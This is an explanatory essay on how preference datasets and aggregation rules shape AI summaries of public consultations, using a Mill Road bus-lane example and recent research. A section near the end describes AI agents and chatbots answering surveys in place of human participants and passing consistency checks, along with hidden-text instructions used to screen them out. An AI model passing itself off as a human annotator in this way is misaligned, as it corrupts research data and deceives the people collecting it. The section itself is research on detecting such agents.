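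With forty replies and room for five points, a group on Mill Road needs eight members to qualify, so the six shopkeepers fall short, but they would qualify if there were room for seven points. The length of the summary therefore affects which minorities count as worth mentioning, and a developer who tells annotators to prefer short summaries has raised the threshold, perhaps without realising it. The rule is also fairly weak, because a summary that mentions only the quicker buses satisfies it if one shopkeeper happens to like them.

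*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared ways of picking a few opinions to represent many, using American discussions about protest. On divisive questions, choosing the most popular opinions left at least as many people with nothing they approved of as choosing at random did. Choosing opinions with support across political groups worked better, but requires knowing people's politics. Rules based on justified representation generally did best when there was room for only two or three opinions. Software had inferred many of the votes, but the results held up on British data where participants had cast them all.

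### Blocking and dissenting

The shopkeepers might get their sentence about deliveries and still strongly object to the rest of the summary. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Habermas Machine gives minorities influence only on average, and that its voting rule can override a minority to please a slight majority. The paper proposes guaranteeing every group the power to block statements in proportion to its size. Under its rule, the proportional veto core, 30% of the participants can rule out a statement if they all prefer the same 70% of the alternatives to it.

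When vetoes are proportional to a coalition's size, a single dissenter in a group of five choosing among sixteen drafts can rule out the three they like least. Five people with three vetoes each can remove at most fifteen drafts, so at least one always survives. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that proportional vetoes never rule out every option, as *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) explains.

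A veto protects a dissenter only if better drafts are available. If all sixteen drafts omit the deliveries, the dissenter can veto three but will still get one of the other thirteen. Chooi and colleagues accept that the drafts must come from a source that participants find broadly acceptable, and so far they have tested their method only on preferences generated by ChatGPT. In a simulated election, the reward model would cast the vetoes, so the protection would also depend on how accurately it predicts dissenters' preferences. If it predicts them badly, it will block the wrong drafts.

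Recording dissent is cruder than having a model predict it, but probably more dependable. A council can let people who object to a summary add their own paragraph, much as judges publish dissenting opinions. The developer should make that paragraph a fixed part of the format. Otherwise, if annotators prefer summaries that end in agreement, training on their preferences would gradually remove it.

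### Oversampling and equal weight

The straightforward way to learn more about a small group is to oversample it, which means recruiting more of its members than its share of the population calls for. If the panel of 300 included 60 people from the 2% group instead of six, the standard error for the group would fall from 20 points to about 6.5. But the group would then supply a fifth of the judgements, and the other annotators could reasonably ask why theirs count for less.

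When the aim is to measure opinion, weighting settles the dispute. Each of the 60 counts as a tenth of a person and each of the remaining 240 as about 1.2, which restores the group to 2% of the total. The effective sample size for the whole population falls from 300 to about 250, a modest loss in exchange for knowing what the group thinks.

Training is more difficult, and the difficulty depends largely on the kind of reward model. Some reward models give each summary a single score meant to apply to everybody, so each additional annotator adds a vote on what a good summary looks like. Oversampling without weights gives the minority more than an equal say, but adding weights makes the model favor the other 98% again. This conflict has no neat solution, and somebody has to decide openly how much extra influence the group should get.

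The Habermas Machine's reward model instead makes a separate prediction for each person. Extra training data from a minority group should make the predictions for its members more accurate, while each member still has one vote in the simulated election. The majority loses very little, so developers have good reason to oversample minorities. They should be more careful when oversampling for the model that writes the drafts, because the extra annotators affect the drafts everyone chooses from.

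Another objection to oversampling is that someone has to pick the groups. If a developer recruits extra disabled residents, shopkeepers will complain that they should have been oversampled too. The developer can't always rely on a census to find the groups either, since neither of DeliberationBank's minorities appears in one. For a tool that deals with one subject, the developer can first ask people a short question about it and recruit more of those who give the rarer answers. That won't work for a national tool that covers many subjects, from prisons to buses. Its developer will have to settle for oversampling groups that government decisions often affect, publish the list, and add to it when people complain.

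A developer should oversample small groups in the test data, whatever it decides about training. Sixty disabled annotators could show whether the town's summariser works for them. This wouldn't make anyone else's preferences count for less, because test data don't change the model.

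## How questions and options shape the answers

Sixty disabled annotators can choose only between the summaries a developer shows them. If every summary leaves out whether wheelchair users can board from the kerb on Mill Road, the annotators can't ask for that information, and the dataset will record only their preferences between inadequate summaries. Some annotators may also have no opinion about which summary is better, but will pick one because the form requires an answer. So a preference dataset also requires that the annotators had a view and could express it.

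### What 15,000 people chose

Developers usually generate candidate answers by asking a language model the same question several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta, tested whether this produces the range of answers people want. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose the best of four answers to each.

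The researchers had picked three of the answers by hand to represent different values. Most sets used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational ones (reason, individual choice). The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and having a say in decisions. Each set had one answer from each end of a scale and one balanced answer. The fourth was the answer Meta's Llama 3.3 model normally gave.

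A traditional or survival choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular or self-expressive one 1. Each person's score on a scale was the average of their choices. The researchers then scored 21 models on their answers to the same requests, using GPT-4o to classify the answers. People in every country were spread widely across both scales, while nearly all the models, when answering in English, scored near the secular and self-expressive ends. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on each scale as the lowest-scoring model. The five countries looked much alike, and people disagreed mostly with others in their own country, so building one model per country wouldn't help much.

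The 41% figure probably exaggerates the gap because the main analysis leaves out Llama's normal answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time and Indians 35% of the time. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had a good reason to exclude it, since it usually leaned secular or self-expressive and so gave that side two of the four options. When they put it back, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people in each country still leaned towards survival values.

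Leaving it out also means each person's score is based on very few choices. An American saw about 14 relevant requests, or seven per scale if evenly divided, and dropping 61% of the choices leaves about three per scale. Someone who picked at random among the three remaining answers each time would typically score a quarter of the scale away from the middle. The models' scores average many more answers, so they vary much less by chance. Some of the apparent diversity among people is therefore probably noise.

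The shortage of options is better established because it doesn't depend on anyone's score. When a model answered the same request four times, the set included at least one survival answer 30% of the time and at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, so a person who wanted a traditional answer usually had none to choose.

### Training on narrow options

To find out whether this matters for training, the researchers took the opening questions from PRISM and replaced its participants with GPT-4o, which always chose the answer closest to a given value. These choices reflect a single preference and aren't affected by boredom, so if a model trained on them doesn't learn that preference, the candidate answers are the most likely reason.

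The table gives results for two Llama models trained directly on the comparisons, which is one common method. Each figure is how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer closer to the value than the original model's. A model that had learned nothing would score 50%.

| Value the annotator always preferred | Trained on PRISM's original answers | Trained on deliberately varied answers |
|---|---|---|
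| Traditional | 53–56% | 81–82% |
| Secular-rational | 52–53% | 64–70% |
| Survival | 60–62% | 81–85% |
| Self-expression | 62–63% | 87–96% |

The models learned very little about traditional values from the original answers and only somewhat more about survival values, even though those answers came from 21 models and PRISM is among the most varied datasets available. Three other methods gave broadly similar results, except that a model shown ten examples without training learned little about survival values even when the answers were varied. GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results, so the percentages may be too high. But it did so for both columns, and the difference between them comes from the options.

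A summariser for Mill Road could fail in the same way. If both summaries in every pair report what "most residents" want and neither mentions deliveries, a thousand shopkeepers could annotate the data without teaching the model to mention deliveries.

### Making the options differ

Zhang, Milli and colleagues produced the varied answers by a simple method called negatively-correlated sampling:

1. The developer asks the model once for four answers that represent diverse values, instead of asking four times for one answer.
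2. The model writes the four in a row, so it has the earlier answers in view when it writes the later ones.
3. Once the set contains a secular answer, another secular answer becomes less likely. This is the negative correlation.
4. The annotator chooses among the four as usual.

With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value. One model prompted this way gave more useful options than 21 models answering independently.

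Asking a model repeatedly for drafts is a poor way to draw out a point it rarely mentions. If a model mentions the loading hours in one draft out of 25, the chance that at least one of four independent drafts mentions them is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. To raise that to 60%, the developer would need 23 drafts, which is more summaries of a bus consultation than anyone will compare.

The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap is valuable for studying disagreement. Most earlier datasets have one annotator per prompt, so they can't show whether two people would choose differently from the same options.

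The annotators are less representative than the 15,000 people in the survey. Among the Americans, 77% had at least a college degree. The researchers extracted a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't balance it on education. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. Such difficulties can also leave a dataset with too few older people.

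### Who decides what counts as different

Someone has to choose the values along which answers should vary. For the survey, the researchers took four candidate dimensions from earlier literature and tested them on about 200 people in each country. If none of the prepared answers suited these participants, they could describe one that did. The two Inglehart–Welzel scales divided people most, so the researchers focused on them. The pilot gave participants some chance to correct the researchers, but the researchers still wrote the first list and interpreted the replies.

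For the dataset, the researchers left the choice largely to Llama, which had to interpret "diverse values" itself. That may work for advice about mothers, but for Mill Road it could produce a communitarian summary and an individualist one that both omit the loading hours. Residents are likely to disagree about whether a summary gives the numbers, whether it reports practical harm, and how much space it gives a minority. A developer should tell the model to vary those things, and could ask residents to add to the list. The facts must stay the same in every summary, because a model told to vary its summaries may also invent a different count.

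The choice of prompts matters just as much. Llama also wrote the 1,146 preset prompts for Community Alignment, under instructions to avoid politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Annotators could raise these subjects in their own prompts, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss religion, politics or family. But only the preset prompts are meant to show how different people judge the same answers, so the dataset is weakest on disagreement about politics, the subject on which a consultation tool most needs data.

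A developer can make the options less restrictive by adding "neither of these" and a text box where annotators can say what is missing. If a fifth of annotators choose "neither of these" and write "deliveries", the developer learns before training that the candidates need rewriting.

### Answers without opinions

A wider choice doesn't help someone who has no preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who were asked the same political question twice, months apart, answered almost at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "don't know" as an option can change a survey's results a lot.

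Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference datasets have the same problem. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They think developers have spent years improving how they combine annotators' answers without checking that the answers express preferences at all. They accept that people usually have a real preference when one text is clearly better, but they are concerned about contested judgements, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or harmful. Deciding whether 26 to 14 is "most" or "divided" seems to be one of these.

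What psychologists call a constructed preference lies between a firm opinion and none at all. A person forms it on the spot from whatever the question makes noticeable. People react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing. Annotator 17 may never have thought about how to describe a split vote. If the instructions mention fairness, the annotator thinks of the shopkeepers and prefers B, but if they mention accuracy, the annotator prefers A. Neither answer is random, but a developer who used only one set of instructions would mistake the effect of the wording for an opinion about summaries.

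Annotators with firm opinions may also be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. On Mill Road, imagine that 60 of 100 annotators take "the better summary" to mean the more detailed one and choose B, while 40 take it to mean the one more exact about numbers and choose A. The dataset records a 60–40 split, but all 100 might agree that B is more detailed and A more exact, and disagree only about the word "better". Asking about each quality separately, as the DeliberationBank researchers did, would reveal this. Training on the single question would teach the model to favour detail because most annotators took "better" to mean "more detailed".

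### Testing whether an answer holds still

Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether people give the same answer when nothing important has changed. For Mill Road the tests could look like this:

| What the developer changes | Example | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The date | Annotator 17 sees A and B again a week later | There may be no opinion |
| The wording | "More even-handed" replaces "fairer" | The wording helped create the preference |
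| The order | B comes before A | The annotator chooses by position |
| The case | The swimming pool consultation has a similar split | The annotator has no settled view on describing minorities |

None of these tests would catch the problem with "better", because someone who always reads it as "more detailed" will be perfectly consistent.

Few existing datasets repeat questions, but the researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave the same answer from the same model ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes and 14 to constructed preferences. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could be read as balanced or evasive.

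The labels depend on the researchers' judgement about which subjects people could have preferences about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they thought nobody could have a real preference about such things. But PRISM's participants rated several answers side by side at the start of each conversation, so a greeting might have scored 10 next to a better one and 100 next to a worse one. Because the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases, we also can't tell from these 25 how common non-attitudes are.

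The evidence on wording comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in about 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a version that used different technical terms. Three pairs are not many, and a layperson may not realise that two technical phrases mean the same thing. That would be a reason not to rely on laypeople's ratings of reactor questions.

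### The 18.6% of verdicts that changed

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random selections of that person's ratings. They then split the annotators at the median consistency, repeatedly drew groups of five, and compared the groups' majority verdicts. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average.

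If this is right, inconsistent annotators make the combined verdict more lenient, and collecting more of their ratings wouldn't correct it.

The 18.6% figure may be two separate results added together. The appendix counts 17 requests whose verdict flipped when only the more consistent half of annotators voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has about 150 requests, so these are roughly 11% and 7%. The paper also doesn't report how many verdicts would flip if half the annotators were dropped at random. Some would, because the groups have five people and some requests are close to the cutoff.

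The measure itself is a bigger problem. Imagine that two people rate five requests about cruelty to animals. One gives all five a 95. The other gives 20 to a question about how vets recognise abuse and 95 to a request for a gruesome story. The second person's ratings vary more within the theme, so that person is scored as less consistent, though they may have read more carefully. This could also help explain why "consistent" annotators were harsher, since people who call everything in a theme harmful will vary little within it. Developers should instead use repeated and reworded questions, which don't have this flaw.

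### Who gets filtered out

Even a good consistency test could exclude people with a legitimate claim to be heard. Someone who sees merit in both Mill Road summaries may choose A on Monday and B on Friday, and that ambivalence is part of public opinion. Someone reading in a second language may answer two versions of a question differently because one is easier to understand. Dropping both groups would favor confident, fluent people, who aren't necessarily better judges of what is fair.

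Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict inconsistency in PluriHarms from age, race, gender, education, income, politics and several psychological traits, and found almost no relationship. Filtering would therefore not have removed any of those groups wholesale. They advise against discarding every unstable answer, and suggest giving partly consistent answers less weight, reviewing cases before excluding anyone, and letting annotators say "unsure" without penalty. The "unsure" option lets ambivalent people report their ambivalence instead of giving answers that look inconsistent.

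The reply is more convincing for demographic groups than for fluency, which they didn't test. Community Alignment shows how the problem could arise. Its annotators had to explain many of their choices in English, whatever language they were judging, so that auditors could check the explanations. The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality or performance checks. This probably removed many careless workers, but it may also have removed some who could judge an Italian text well but struggled to write about it in English.

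Removing bad questions would be safer and more practical than removing inconsistent annotators. If a third of annotators change their answer when the order changes, the candidates are probably too alike to be worth comparing. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of items, which adds about $250 to a $5,000 project, but say it takes at least 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person's consistency. At the recommended rate, each annotator would need to do roughly 200 to 400 comparisons. The median annotator did 67 for Community Alignment and 19 for PRISM. In most datasets, repeats could therefore help identify unreliable questions but would provide very little evidence about which annotators are unreliable.

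### Quick answers and considered ones

People can answer a question consistently without having thought about it. A considered preference is one they hold after receiving information, reflecting or discussing the question, and it may differ from their first answer.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling in the late 1980s to measure this difference. A random sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small moderated groups, questions competing experts, then answers the survey again. In 2019, an event called America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters for a long weekend. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports large changes in participants' policy opinions compared with a control group. Republicans and Democrats also moved closer together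 on many of the issues that divided them most.

The control group makes it unlikely that the changes came from people answering at random twice. But a deliberative poll combines reading, discussion and expert advice, so it's hard to tell which of them changed people's minds. The Habermas Machine's assembly shifted its view on prisons without experts or a briefing, so people may not always need them to change their minds.

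Both studies measured opinions about policy, and people may be less likely to change their minds about which summary is better. A developer could test this cheaply by having annotators choose between A and B after a minute's reading, as they normally do, then read all forty replies, talk to somebody who had chosen differently, and choose again. If 5% switched, the quick answers would be good enough, but if 40% did, the developer would have been training the summariser on preferences that many people abandon once they read the material. The developer would need to exclude the second answers from any consistency test, which would otherwise penalise people for learning something.

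Considered preferences aren't always the right ones to learn from. After an evening's discussion, the annotators know more than the residents who will read the summary, and may no longer notice that it is confusing. A quick answer from the person who wrote the reply is fine for a question like "Does this summary represent what you wrote?" Discussion is more useful for general rules, such as when to call a town "divided". The shopkeepers are entitled to a reason for the rule, and people who have argued about it are more likely to be able to give one.

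### Answers written by AI

All of this assumes that the annotators are answering for themselves. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which language models affect online studies. Participants may use a model to help with their answers, or have an AI agent complete the whole study. They may also behave differently because they know AI is around, for instance by avoiding phrases that sound like a chatbot. The main concern the paper raises about AI-shaped answers is that they vary less than human ones and lean towards Western norms, so they hide real differences of opinion.

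How often participants use AI to answer surveys depends heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk of using AI, but could not confirm who had. The suspected AI answers were longer (a median of 31 words instead of 12) and more alike. Only 11% of them included a request to delete the drone operators' data, compared with about 30% of the other answers. On multiple-choice questions, the suspected AI users said they were more comfortable with drones filming them in private places such as bedrooms, either because of the AI or because they were clicking carelessly.

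Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents taking entire surveys. They first gave their tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026. The Prolific rate was not significantly different from the in-person rate. The tests never caught an agent built with full knowledge of them, but running it cost about six times what a participant earned, so the researchers doubt that many such agents are in use for now. The tests may also miss people who only get help from a chatbot.

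These results are fairly reassuring about Prolific, which supplied the participants for PRISM and DeliberationBank, but they aren't conclusive, because both surveys relied heavily on signs of AI use that preference datasets often lack. When an annotator types an opinion, the developer can check the keystrokes and the writing style. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers said they had noticed AI-generated ones, mostly from the style. But if an annotator asks a chatbot which of two summaries is better, the dataset records only the letter B, which has no style to check. A dataset could then consist of one model's choices between candidates written by another, even though people were paid to choose, and it would reproduce the narrow range of values that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found.

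Filtering annotators by consistency could increase the share of AI respondents in a dataset. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) warns that consistency tests may fail to detect them, since models are good at expressing plausible preferences. Suppose ten of 100 annotators are chatbots, and all ten are in the more consistent half. Dropping the other half would double the chatbots' share from 10% to 20%. A developer therefore has to screen for AI before testing for consistency.

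Screening can include instructions in invisible text that only software will read, and a polite request not to use AI. Xu and Malkin suspected none of the 50 Prolific participants who received the polite request of using AI, though the group is too small to show that the request was the reason. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. Suspected AI use fell, but 29% of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

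For some judgements, it may be worth meeting annotators in person again. If the town invites sixty of them to the library for an evening, they can read the forty replies, ask what "better" means, object that neither summary mentions the kerb, and argue with one another before they choose. They would also find it awkward to have a chatbot do the task. Meetings are too slow for collecting tens of thousands of comparisons, and they exclude people who can't attend in the evening unless the town also visits them. But a few hundred comparisons made this way could serve as test data. If the online annotators choose differently on the same pairs, the town should find out why before it trains a summariser on their answers.

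## How conflicting answers are combined

Even careful annotators disagree about which of two summaries is better. A reward model gives each summary one score, so training has to combine their conflicting choices into a single ranking. Any method for doing that is an aggregation rule, as is the method for counting votes in an election, but developers rarely name the one they use. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) identifies whether to preserve disagreement or average it out as one of the choices developers face, and finds that technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that training can apply a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

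### The voting rule inside the formula

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for training a reward model, gives every candidate i a score r(i). It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring i to j is:

P(i over j) = e^r(i) ÷ (e^r(i) + e^r(j))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. For each recorded choice, training adds a penalty, known as the loss:

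loss = log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen candidate's score is 1 point higher than the other's, and 1.31 if it is 1 point lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty.

The formula treats disagreement between people as one person's hesitation. If 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, it handles their choices as though one person had answered a hundred times and chosen A 60 times. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the choice but the reward model never receives it. They prove that the best-fitting scores then rank the candidates by Borda score, the share of comparisons each candidate wins against the others, averaged over annotators. This is the same points system under which "rush hour only" beat keeping the lane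 by nine points to eight.

The theorem describes an ideal case, in which annotators compare all pairs equally often, there are unlimited comparisons, and every candidate can have its own score. The proof is short:

1. At the best-fitting scores, a small change to any one score can't reduce the total penalty. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is therefore zero.
2. For candidate i, that derivative is proportional to the average, over its opponents, of the model's predicted chance that i wins minus the share of annotators who actually chose i. Setting it to zero makes i's average predicted win rate equal to its Borda score.
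3. Count each candidate as tying with itself, so that all candidates face the same list of opponents. A higher score then always means a higher predicted win rate, so the candidate with the higher Borda score must also have the higher r.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players. The equation guarantees that the model gets each candidate's total wins right, but not the result of any particular contest.

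### Sixty prefer A, and B wins

In the Mill Road example, summary A says that most residents want to keep the bus lane, and summary B says that residents are divided and mentions the loading hours. We can add a third summary, C, which is a weaker paraphrase of B: "Opinions are mixed. The lane helps buses but causes problems for shops." Of 100 annotators, 60 rank the summaries A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

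A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, so its Borda score is 0.6. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, which averages 0.7. C wins 40% against A and none against B, for a score of 0.2. B therefore comes first, although 60% of the annotators put A first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the same choices gives B a score of 0.31, A a score of 0 and C a score of −1.24, and these predictions:

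| Contest | What annotators chose | What the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% A | 42% A |
| A against C | 60% A | 78% A |
| B against C | 100% B | 82% B |

The model predicts that most people prefer B to A, although most annotators said the opposite. Adding a million more annotators in the same proportions wouldn't correct this error. A summariser trained with this reward model would learn to write "divided".

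If the developer removes C, A wins by 60 to 40. A also wins if the developer keeps C but records only the majority's choice for each pair, because A wins both its contests. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep the majority label and discard the rest as noise. That changes the aggregation rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks candidates by the number of majority contests they win. The council would therefore get opposite summaries of the same choices, depending on which of two routine methods the developer used to prepare them.

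There is a case for B. Borda rewards broadly acceptable candidates, and critics complain that it therefore favours bland ones. Nobody ranked B last, while 40 people ranked A last, and a divided town might reasonably want the summary that nobody hates. But A came last on those 40 lists only because C was included. With one summary of each kind, ranking A last would mean only that those 40 people preferred the other summary.

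Adding an option can reverse the result even when it isn't a paraphrase of an existing one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Between blue and red alone, blue wins by three votes to two. When green is included and an option earns a point each time someone ranks it above another, red wins by seven points to six, because everyone ranks it above green.

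### Winning with a tenth of the annotators

Suppose a share p of the annotators support B. With C in the dataset, A's Borda score is 1 − p and B's is (1 + p) ÷ 2, so B wins whenever p is above one third. Each further paraphrase that everyone ranks below B lowers this threshold. With k paraphrases in total, B needs support from more than 1 ÷ (k + 2) of the annotators, which is a quarter for two paraphrases and a tenth for eight. This can happen without any annotator changing their mind or the developer intending it. A language model asked repeatedly for drafts tends to return the same answer in different words, so the way the developer samples candidates partly determines whose preference prevails.

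Since the 1980s, election theorists have wanted voting rules to be unaffected by clones, meaning near-identical candidates. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts this idea to reward models, where the candidates are texts. Adding a near-copy of an existing text should hardly change any score, and the copy should score about the same as the original. The paper proves that standard training does not meet these requirements and proposes a version that does. This version weights each candidate by how much of the space of possible texts is closer to it than to any other candidate, so two near-copies share the weight one of them would have had.

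Procaccia and colleagues tested the standard and weighted models on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding clones changed the topic the standard model scored highest from romance to art, while the weighted model's scores barely changed. The researchers don't claim to know how often clones cause trouble in real datasets.

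A would still lose on Mill Road with the weighting. If A gets half the weight and B and C a quarter each, the share of annotators who must prefer B to A for B to win rises only from 33.3% to 37.5%, and B has 40%. The guarantee covers only copies so close that annotators hardly care which they get. If the annotators couldn't tell B from C and split evenly between them, A would win even without weights, by 0.6 to 0.45. B wins because C is a slightly worse paraphrase of it, which gives B a hundred wins over C.

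The weights also depend on how similar the texts are, which is usually measured with embeddings. Blair and colleagues found that embeddings often place a text closer to its opposite than to a paraphrase, so the method might treat "most want to keep it" and "most want to remove it" as clones. Procaccia and colleagues also suggest grouping similar candidates before training. If a person grouped B and C together, A would win by 60 to 40.

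### When every annotator agrees and the model doesn't

A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every text. It can therefore score summaries no annotator has seen, but it can't set each summary's score independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studied the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The best-fitting model can then rank one candidate above another even when every annotator preferred the other, which ordinary voting rules never do.

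Suppose the model uses only two features of a summary, its detail and its fairness to the minority. The annotators all care mostly about fairness and a little about detail, but the summaries in the dataset differ enormously in detail and hardly at all in fairness. If something limits the size of the weights, the model reduces its penalty most by putting nearly all the weight on detail. It then gives a lower score to a summary that is slightly fairer but slightly less detailed than its rival. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that disagreement between annotators can limit the weights in this way, since any confident score incurs a large penalty when some people chose the other way.

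A somewhat more flexible model doesn't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width with limits on their parameters, some set of comparisons produces the same failure. They don't show how often this happens.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) estimate how often models reverse unanimous and majority preferences, using rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, in which each member of a five-person group ranked four statements. A simple Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2% of the preferences on which all five agreed, and 22.7% of those held by a majority but not by everyone. Their own method, which penalises such reversals, reduced these rates to 0.4% and 1.7%. They appear to have tested both models on the same elections they used to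 fit them, so the gap may be smaller on new statements. The result also does not apply to the Habermas Machine itself, which predicts each person's ranking separately and then holds a simulated election.

Better comparisons can help the simple model respect unanimous preferences again. Hollender and Kraiczy show that it does so if the comparisons cover every kind of difference between texts evenly and the differences are equally large, though it can still contradict majority preferences. A developer can't meet these conditions exactly, but can include some pairs of summaries that differ in little besides fairness.

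### Tactical annotators

Some people may vote tactically once they understand that their choices work like votes. A's supporters on Mill Road can make their summary win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. If 21 of the 60 do so, B's Borda score falls to 0.595 and A wins with 0.6. The dataset would then contain 21 false statements about which paraphrase is better, with nothing to identify them as false.

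Recruiting local people and telling them what the data are for is desirable for other reasons, but it makes tactical answers more likely. A freelancer who compares summaries of distant consultations has little reason to answer tactically compared with a shopkeeper who knows that the council will use the tool next year.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, one annotator who disagrees with everyone else can move the result almost arbitrarily far from what the group wants by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about. The paper also proves that any training method under which annotators never gain by lying can, in the worst case, deliver only 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction, where k is the number of annotators. The reason is an old theorem about elections, by which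 a rule immune to lying must in essence either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

These are worst cases, and a proposed compromise does better under extra assumptions. It fits a separate model to each annotator's choices and takes the median of the fitted parameters, allowing for uncertainty in each. One person who exaggerates can shift an average a lot but can hardly move a median. Annotators have little incentive to lie if each has judged enough varied examples. However, the developer must know which annotator made each choice, and a pooled dataset doesn't record that.

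*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies two rules that are fully immune to strategic lying by annotators when preferences take a simple mathematical form. One holds a separate majority vote on each choice the system will face. The other, called random dictatorship, picks an annotator at random and follows that person's preferences. Under random dictatorship, annotators can only hurt themselves by lying, and each side's chance of winning matches its share of the annotators.

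### What other rules do to majorities and minorities

The rules give different results for the same 100 annotators:

| Rule | Result | Effect on the 60 and the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda (ordinary pooled training) | B | A paraphrase overturns the majority |
| Copeland or Schulze | A | The 60 get their way |
| Nash learning | A, every time | The 60 get their way |
| Random dictatorship | A with a 60% chance, B with 40% | Each side wins in proportion to its size |
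| Maximin welfare | A or B | The less satisfied side decides |
| Separate reward models | Both | Neither side loses until someone has to pick |

Copeland ignores the size of a victory, so A would win whether it had 51 supporters or 99. It also often produces ties. Suppose D is a summary that only lists the points residents made, and 35 annotators rank A, B, D, another 33 rank B, D, A, and the last 32 rank D, A, B. Then A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats D by 68 to 32, and D beats A by 65 to 35, so all three tie with one win each. This pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, can arise even when every annotator is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that whenever no candidate beats all the others, there must be a cycle.

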